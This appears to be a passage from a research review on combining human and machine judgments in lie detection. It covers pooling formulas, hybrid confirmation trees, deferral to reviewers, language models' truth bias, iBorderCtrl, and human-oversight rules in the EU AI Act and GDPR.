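Confidence ratings helped the formula weight each judgment. On the most distorted photographs, combining the labels alone gave 64% accuracy. Adding both members' confidence and a correction for each one's typical mistakes raised it to 75%. People's confidence could help a lie-detection formula much less, because it is almost unrelated to their accuracy.

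### Pooling judgments by formula

The largest test of pooling comes from medical diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 answers that physicians had entered on an online platform, covering 2,133 written cases, with answers to the same cases from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each answer was a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Software converted the diagnoses into standard medical codes, so two names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned one point for being first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of its source. The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

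Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Still, combining any of the five with a single physician's answer was more accurate than using either alone, because the model and the physician missed different diagnoses. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time.

When people and AI systems both got a diagnosis wrong, they also tended to give different wrong answers. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so wrong answers spread across many diagnoses while correct ones accumulate on one. With only two labels, a person and a classifier who are both wrong about a statement have given it the same label, so their agreement makes the error look more certain. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, notes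 that the benefit applies particularly to open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no decisions.

The doctors worked from written descriptions instead of seeing patients, and the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The best model also gained least from a physician's help, so today's much stronger models would probably gain less.

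Anyone could test pooling for lie detection on Kleinberg and Verschuere's public data. But their unaided judges did barely better than chance (AUC 0.52), so the best formula would give their judgments almost no weight. An agency would also have to set the weights. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a more refined formula for language models, but it too requires cases with known answers to estimate how accurate each member is and how much their judgments overlap. An agency seldom has such cases, and weights estimated from volunteers who lied on instruction might not suit real claimants.

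A simpler method needs no weights. In a "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and a machine judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give its accuracy when all errors are independent, where *h* is the accuracy of each person and *m* that of the machine:

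accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*)

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right, and only the machine is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. If both people are guessing, the combined accuracy is halfway between the machine's accuracy and 50%, which is 59.5% for a 69% classifier. For the combined judgment to match that classifier, each person would have to be right about 60% of the time.

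Berger and colleagues simulated the method with existing answers from six datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The method was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, but the machine alone was more accurate than the method in all six datasets.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) then compared the tree with ordinary advice in ten datasets, including Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by about 4.5 points overall. People who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time. The second person also rejected fewer of the AI's wrong answers in disputed cases, 47% compared with 80% for people who received advice. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases,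 so the gains were larger than the losses.

The method works less well for deception, as the hotel reviews show. Unaided people were right 51.1% of the time, so the formula gives about 70% for the tree, well below the program's 87%. A second person was needed for 49% of the reviews. The tree still beat plain advice but did worse than three of the designs in which people saw an explanation or other help along with the label.

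### Sending selected cases to a person

Another option is to let the machine decide most cases and send the rest to people. If *s* is the share of cases that go to a person, and *h* and *m* are the accuracies of the person and the machine on those particular cases, then:

change in accuracy = *s*(*h* − *m*)

Suppose a person takes over 20% of cases. If the machine is right on 55% of these and the person on 65%, overall accuracy rises by two points. If the person is right on only 50%, it falls by one point. Sending the machine's uncertain cases to a person therefore helps only if the person is more accurate on them. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's data, people were not more accurate on most of the uncertain statements, so this design failed on those.

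Computer scientists have two main ways of choosing the cases. In selective prediction, which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces back to work by Chow in 1970, a program can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and does so when it expects a larger penalty from its own errors. In learning to defer, the program also learns from an expert's past decisions, so it can hand over the cases on which the expert is likely to do better. Mozannar and Sontag developed such a method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), and later researchers extended it to several experts.

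When reviewers are competent, giving them only the cases a machine is uncertain about can save work, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography* describes a breast-cancer screening design by Dutch researchers in which radiologists read only the scans about which an AI was uncertain. Applied retrospectively to more than 40,000 examinations, the design would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of women recalled or cancers found.

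Learning to defer would probably not help with unaided lie detection. If judges were close to chance on every kind of statement, the program would learn to stop sending them cases. It would also need a record of which of their past decisions were right.

A better reason to send a statement to a person may be that the person can check it. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that interviewers should let people give a free account first, then introduce independent evidence late and gradually, so that liars contradict the evidence or themselves. An interviewer who does this has information that a text classifier lacks, which could make *h* much larger than *m*. A classifier could help choose whom to interview, though nobody seems to have tested this with interviewers who use this method. The method also requires independent evidence, which may be scarce for statements about holiday plans.

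### Asking only how detailed a statement is

People may contribute more if they don't have to decide who is lying. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked judges to consider only how fully a statement described details such as people, places, actions and times. A fixed rule can then convert a rating of that detail into a label. In one of their nine studies, statements that scored at least six out of ten were classified as truthful and the rest as deceptive.

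In most of the studies, the liars were students who had staged the theft of an exam and then claimed to have been on campus for ordinary reasons. The honest students described what they had done there. Zickfeld and Elbæk later repeated two of the experiments with 549 new participants (*A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, 2025).

| Material | Detail only | Comparison group |
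|---|---|---|
| Written alibis, two studies | 65% and 67% | 50% and 52% (any signs they liked) |
| Live interviews with 44 students | 79% | None |
| Interview transcripts, no cut-off | 59% | 54% (four signs) |
| Shortened transcripts, cut-off of six | 66% | 59% (four signs) |
| Replication, no cut-off | 62% | 64% (four signs) |
| Replication, cut-off of six | 67% | 64% (four signs) |

The figures for written alibis come from ratings averaged over several judges, so individual judges probably did worse. The 79% is promising because interviewers reached it on the spot, but it is based on only 44 decisions, 35 of them correct, and has a confidence interval of roughly 65% to 89%. Using the rule in that study also produced more errors on lies than on truths, with 91% of truths and 67% of lies classified correctly.

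The other studies compared average ratings instead of counting correct labels. In one, judges rated detail equally well whether or not they knew the purpose was to detect lies, so their stereotypes about liars did not seem to interfere. In another, judges who rated how much a speaker looked away gave liars and honest speakers almost the same scores. A simple judgment therefore helps only if the chosen sign is informative.

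The cut-off may matter more than restricting people to one sign. In the study of shortened transcripts, only the group that rated detail received a cut-off, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the replication, people who rated detail without a cut-off did slightly worse than people who used four signs. With the cut-off they did about three points better, although the evidence for that difference was weak. A fixed cut-off prevents truth bias from leading judges to give a vague statement the benefit of the doubt.

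A suitable cut-off may be hard to set outside the laboratory. Brennen and Magnussen warn that people who judge a series of statements learn what is normal for that series. Someone judging a single statement has nothing to compare it with, and an account that seems detailed for a conversation at a border may have too little detail for a police interview. Brennen and Magnussen suggest testing methods on each participant's first decision only.

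Verschuere and colleagues list other limits. The liars in their research were told to lie, and people with more at stake might add detail to seem credible. The rule suits accounts of past events by people who are willing and able to describe them. It could fail for accounts of plans, since the deceptive plans in Kleinberg and Verschuere's collection were slightly longer than the honest ones.

The study did not compare the rule with a classifier or combine the two. If a person using the rule is right 66% of the time and a classifier is right 69% of the time, averaging the person's ratings with the classifier's scores would give about 74% accuracy with independent errors, or 71% with a correlation of 0.4. Either would improve on the classifier alone, but a classifier that counts words may already pick up much of the same detail, which would reduce the gain. A language model could also rate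 detail, and if it did so as well as people, the combination would no longer need a person.

### Learning from outcomes

People might learn when to override a machine if they found out after each case whether they or the machine was right, but most experiments don't include this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback. Participants learned the correct answers during the main task in only ten of the studies.

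As in the original, a positive *g* means that people and AI together beat whichever did better alone.

| | Comparisons | Average *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The evidence that feedback matters overall is weak. The Bayes factor is 2.4, meaning the data are 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none. It rises to 21, which is strong evidence, among studies with explanations, and falls to 0.59, which slightly favours no difference, among studies without them. Berger, Burton and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. That would fit the hotel-review experiments, where people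 saw highlighted words while judging but never learned which labels were wrong.

However, both intervals for feedback include zero, so the reanalysis doesn't establish that people with feedback beat the better of human or machine alone. The 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations come from only four studies. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could be due to the tasks researchers chose. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger, Burton and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies one at a time. They also note that most studies report only an average over all cases, which could hide improvement in the later ones.

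The ten studies with feedback used tasks such as predicting reoffending, screening baggage and sorting recyclables, and none was about lies. On *Golden Balls*, unaided viewers who learned the truth after every clip did no better than viewers who never learned it. In three datasets that recorded every decision, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when the task offered informative signals. If a lie detector's wrong labels look just like its right ones, feedback can at most raise people's accuracy to the machine's, by teaching them to stop overriding it.

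Real cases also give misleading feedback. If an agency investigates only the people it accuses, reviewers will learn about some of their false accusations but almost never about the lies they believed. They could easily conclude that they accuse too many people, even while missing most of the liars. An agency could correct for this by mixing in statements it knows to be true or false and telling reviewers the answers afterwards. Most of the false statements would probably have to come from people who lied on request, so reviewers might get better at spotting only that kind of lie.

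## Reasons for human review beyond measured accuracy

An agency might want a person to check a lie detector's accusations even if checking lowers accuracy in experiments. One reason is that programs fail on statements unlike those they learned from, although nobody has shown that reviewers notice these failures. Another is that a decision that harms somebody arguably needs a person who can answer for it and hear an appeal. This second reason supports letting people challenge an accusation with new evidence more than it supports routinely checking every label.

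### Classifiers on unfamiliar statements

In *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined 14 English collections of honest and deceptive texts, including product reviews, opinions, court testimony and messages from the strategy game Diplomacy. They trained the language model RoBERTa on one collection at a time and tested it on all of them. Most models did worse on other collections than on the one they were trained on, although the drop was smaller between similar collections.

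Some of the better results are still unimpressive. Velutharambath and Klinger scored the models by F1, which combines the lie detection rate with the share of accusations that are correct (1 is perfect). A model trained on reviews of hotels and electrical appliances scored 0.66 on the Chicago hotel reviews that Lai and Tan also used. Half of the Chicago reviews are fake, so calling all of them deceptive would have scored 0.67. A model trained on the Chicago reviews scored 0.76 on the hotel-and-appliance reviews. The paper gives conflicting counts of the deceptive reviews in that collection, so calling them all deceptive would score 0.46 if 451 of the 1,492 are deceptive, or 0.82 if 1,041 are.

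The signs of lying also change from one collection to another. Fake Chicago reviews contain "I" more often than genuine ones, but in a collection of Amazon book reviews, the genuine ones contain it more often. Honest opinions tend to be longer than dishonest ones, but invented stories from a radio quiz were longer than true ones. A classifier that relied on a sign from one collection could do worse than guessing on another.

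On average, the loss is smaller. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 81.1% for models tested by cross-validation and 76.4% for models tested on a different dataset. That average probably combines easy transfers, such as from one set of reviews to another, with hard ones. Loconte and colleagues also cite studies in which performance fell to chance when the topic changed. Only 24% of the models in their review were tested on a different dataset.

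An agency can therefore learn little about its own cases from published figures. Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues (2023) reviewed 81 studies in *Deception detection with machine learning*. Reported performance ranged from 51% to 100%, and they found few labelled datasets from real life. About a quarter of the reports in the 2026 meta-analysis used the Chicago hotel reviews, and only 12% used statements that researchers could fully verify. Estimated accuracy was 80.5% for online experiments and 62.0% for offline ones, such as laboratory interviews, which are closer to what police and border officers do. The offline figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 45% to 76%.

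### Language models as lie detectors

So far, general-purpose language models haven't avoided the problem of transfer, even though they can judge a statement without any training on lies. Miah and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right almost 80% of the time on court testimony but only slightly more often than chance on hotel reviews, which simple trained classifiers sort with almost 90% accuracy.

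Language models are also biased toward judging people truthful on some material and toward judging them deceptive on other material. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that the models it tested classified between 67% and 99% of statements as truthful, compared with 59% to 64% for people. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on recordings. The model classified 72% of people who talked about their friends as truthful, but it classified more than three quarters of the people questioned about cheating as lying.

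The university's press release, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), reports that in one of the 12 experiments the model correctly classified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It therefore misclassified about four out of five honest people as liars. With equal numbers of lies and truths, those rates give 53% accuracy, about the same as unaided people. On another set of interviews, with a realistic share of liars, the model was right only 15.9% of the time. People have scored above 70% on those interviews, though perhaps with a different share of liars.

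Newer models have improved on this only modestly. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 statements from five collections. Each model judged every statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, once with only a summary of the theory and once with relevant passages from its literature added. Accuracy averaged 54.6% across all 39,200 judgments, and adding the passages made no difference.

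The choice of theory affected how often the models called statements truthful much more than it affected their accuracy. They called 32% of statements truthful with the verifiability approach, which expects honest people to offer checkable details, and 88% with truth-default theory. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the seven theories, so choosing a theory worked much like moving a classifier's cut-off.

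Stronger models have come out since, and Markowitz and Levine gave theirs no labelled examples, although examples improved results in the study by Miah and colleagues. Every condition also included a theory, so we can't tell from the experiment how the models would judge without one. Still, the results suggest that an agency could make a lenient screening program harsh by rewording its instructions, and a reviewer who saw only the labels might not notice the change.

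### Would a reviewer notice the failure?

No lie-detection experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers notice that a classifier has stopped working. Researchers could give judges a program that works well, switch to unfamiliar material without telling them, and count how often the judges override the program. Results from other tasks are discouraging. Fewer than 30% of the people who guessed cities from photographs noticed that their AI's confidence was wrong, and Sele and Chugunova's forecasters changed the model's worst estimates no more often than its other estimates.

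Reviewers who cannot tell when a classifier is failing do little to protect against that failure. Suppose a classifier is right 69% of the time when it works and 50% when it fails, and people are right 54% of the time in both cases. If people replace its labels with their own, accuracy falls by 15 percentage points when the classifier works and rises by 4 when it fails. Replacing the labels therefore improves average accuracy only if the classifier fails on more than 15/19, or 79%, of the material.

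Some failures are easier to spot than others. An officer who saw a program accuse four out of five travellers would surely suspect a fault, because few people expect that many liars in an ordinary queue. But a supervisor could notice the same problem from a weekly count of accusations, without reviewing any cases. A program that classified nearly everyone as truthful would leave reviewers with little to examine, particularly if they saw only accusations.

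Human judgment would help a great deal where people are right 70% of the time and the program 16%. But an agency would have to test the program on its own kind of interview to find this out, and with that result it should stop using the program rather than ask officers to correct it.

### Responsibility and the chance to appeal

In reporting their 2025 experiment, Loconte and colleagues note strong disapproval of leaving high-stakes decisions, such as those in court, to machines. They hope people can use a program's help while remaining responsible for the result. Velutharambath and Klinger consider it unethical to analyse and profile people with lie-detection programs, even almost perfect ones, though they allow that some forensic uses might be defensible.

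These are moral positions, so an accuracy figure can't refute them. But a reviewer who sees only the word "deceptive" can't explain why the program chose it, and so can take responsibility only in a limited sense. The officials who chose the program, its cut-off or its instructions bear more responsibility, and a reviewer's signature weakens responsibility if it shifts the blame away from them.

An appeal lets the accused person add information. If a program classifies a traveller's story about a wedding as a lie, the traveller could show the invitation or give the bride's telephone number. Counting checkable details without checking them distinguishes lies from truths with roughly 60% accuracy, according to a figure that Loconte and colleagues derive from earlier research in their meta-analysis. An official who hears an appeal can check the details and so has more information than the program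 did. Human reversals are most likely to be correct in such cases, though nobody seems to have tested appeals against a lie detector.

Loconte and colleagues also suggest that programs could count meaningful signs in a statement, not only classify it as truthful or deceptive. That would make appeals easier, since a person told that their story lacks checkable details can supply some, while a score of 0.83 is much harder to respond to. To appeal, people also need to know that the program has flagged them, and a traveller whose score leads only to a longer search may never find out.

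The harm of a false accusation is a separate reason for caution. But raising the cut-off for an accusation spares honest people more selectively than reviewers' reversals did in the experiment with fines, where they did no better than coin tosses. Concern for the innocent is therefore a reason to make fewer accusations, whether or not a person reviews them.

### The officers at the iBorderCtrl crossings

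iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded border project, shows how little opportunity a person may have to correct a lie detector. Travellers registered online before their journey, uploaded their documents and answered an animated border guard's questions in front of a webcam. Software analysed their faces for signs of deception and combined the result with other checks to estimate risk. At the border, low-risk travellers were to have a short check and others a longer one. Officers used a hand-held device to compare documents and photographs, and the system then recalculated the risk. Under this design, a human officer took over only after that.

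The officer had not conducted the interview and would already have a risk estimate when meeting the traveller. On *Golden Balls*, warnings were more persuasive when people saw them before forming their own opinion. Officers could correct a mistake about a passport by looking at it, but they had no comparable way to check what the software had inferred from the traveller's face.

The published accuracy figures come from the test with 32 role-players, which is weak evidence of how accurate the system would be with tired travellers at a land border. To measure accuracy there, the project would have had to find out which travellers were lying. A journalist who tried the system in 2019 answered honestly, and it still reported lies. One case can't establish an error rate, but even by the developers' own figures, the system would report lies from about a quarter of honest people.

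### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act does not ban such tools but lists "polygraphs or similar tools" for law enforcement as high-risk systems in Annex III. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, points out that the list treats those for migration, asylum and border control the same way. According to one of the Act's recitals, the list covers these tools only insofar as other EU and national law permits them, so it does not itself authorise their use. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses a traveller while an officer leads the interview. That officer could at least follow up on a doubtful answer, which iBorderCtrl's officers could not do during the animated guard's interview.

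Article 14 of the Act requires that human overseers of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. The article includes no warning about relying on it too little, which was the more common mistake in the lie-detection experiments. An agency could therefore give its officers all of these powers and still make less accurate decisions than the system would have made alone.

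*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the warning on other grounds. The Act requires the companies that provide these systems to enable awareness of the bias, but this focus on providers does not adequately address other causes, namely a system's design and the context in which people use it. The paper also discusses how hard the duty would be to enforce. A court can check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but it is harder to prove that an officer was unaware of the bias at a particular time.

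These duties do not yet apply to lie detectors. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They were delayed partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

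Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, as adopted in 2016, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. A separate directive with a similar rule covers police work on criminal offences.

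European data-protection authorities expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token reviewer is not enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. An agency can more easily show that its officers do more than repeat a score if they often disagree with it. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges could easily have shown this because they in effect ignored the classifier, but they also lost all of the classifier's advantage in accuracy.

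### Whether oversight excuses faulty tools

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimise faulty tools by making them seem safe to adopt without fixing their faults. They also help agencies and vendors avoid blame, because the person who made the final decision appears to be at fault.

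Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it.

This argument applies unusually well to lie detection. A promise that officers will make the final decision could persuade a parliament to accept a program that misclassifies a quarter of honest travellers as liars, although no experiment shows that officers would find the errors. People may also be more willing to use a program they can overrule, but that helps only if the program is worth using.

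Most of the evidence comes from untrained volunteers who had nothing to check a statement against, and officers with case files may do better. The experiments therefore don't prove that human review must fail. This doesn't undermine Green's proposal, however, because Green asks agencies to produce evidence of how well their own officers do.

Another reply is that the AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, risk management and data quality as well as human oversight, so a faulty program should be caught before any officer sees it. How well this works depends on the test material, since a lie detector could score well on volunteers who lied on request and still fail at a border.

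The need for an answerable person is the reason least weakened by Green's criticism, because it does not require reviewers to be good at spotting errors. They must still be able to investigate a complaint and explain their decision. If they can do neither, their presence mainly protects the agency.

### Review that can only clear people

Reviewers who can reverse any label can create new false accusations. An agency could prevent this by letting them change a label from deceptive to truthful but not the reverse. None of the main lie-detection experiments tested this one-way review, although the data from the experiment with fines give some idea of its effect.

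Judges who always saw the label changed 24 "truthful" labels to "deceptive". If they could not tell which labels were wrong, about 18 of those writers were honest and 6 were lying. Blocking these changes would have reduced the number of honest writers accused from 61 to about 43 and the number of liars accused from 94 to about 88. Accuracy would have risen from 56% to about 59%, still well below the classifier's 67%. Judges might also have behaved differently if they had known that they could only clear writers.

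One-way review would affect bail more, because it would forbid judges from detaining anyone the algorithm recommended releasing. Such decisions made up slightly more than half of the overrides in Angelova and colleagues' data.

Whether clearing people does more good than harm depends on how well reviewers choose. Let *v* be the share of the program's accusations that are correct, and let *k* again be the cost of a missed lie relative to a false accusation. If reviewers clear a share *a* of the false accusations and a share *b* of the correct ones, they reduce the total cost when:

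(1 − *v*) × *a* > *k* × *v* × *b*

If a classifier makes 550 accusations and 375 are correct, *v* is 68%. If the two errors are equally bad, reviewers must clear false accusations at more than 2.1 times the rate of correct ones. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which makes *k* about 0.1. The required ratio is then only 0.21, which reviewers would meet even by clearing people at random, but clearing everybody would reduce the harm even more. By Blackstone's standard, accusations must be correct at least 91% of the time to justify punishment, so nobody should be punished based on this classifier's accusations alone.

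The AI Act requires human confirmation for a different technology, systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the rule doesn't require them to check cases where the system finds no match. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

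Suppose that a similar rule applied to the 550 accusations, and that two reviewers judged each accused person independently, without seeing the program's label, and did as well as the average person in Bond and DePaulo's data. Both would confirm the accusation against about 83 of the 375 liars and 27 of the 175 honest people. The rule would clear most of the honest people and raise the share of correct accusations from 68% to about 75%, but it would also clear more than three quarters of the liars whom the program had caught.

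Appeals under the GDPR also usually change decisions only in the person's favour, because people seldom contest a decision that already favours them. They leave the agency with fewer cases to review, and the people who appeal have a reason to bring evidence. The power to reverse an output under Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies in both directions, so an officer could use it to accuse a traveller whom the program had classified as truthful.
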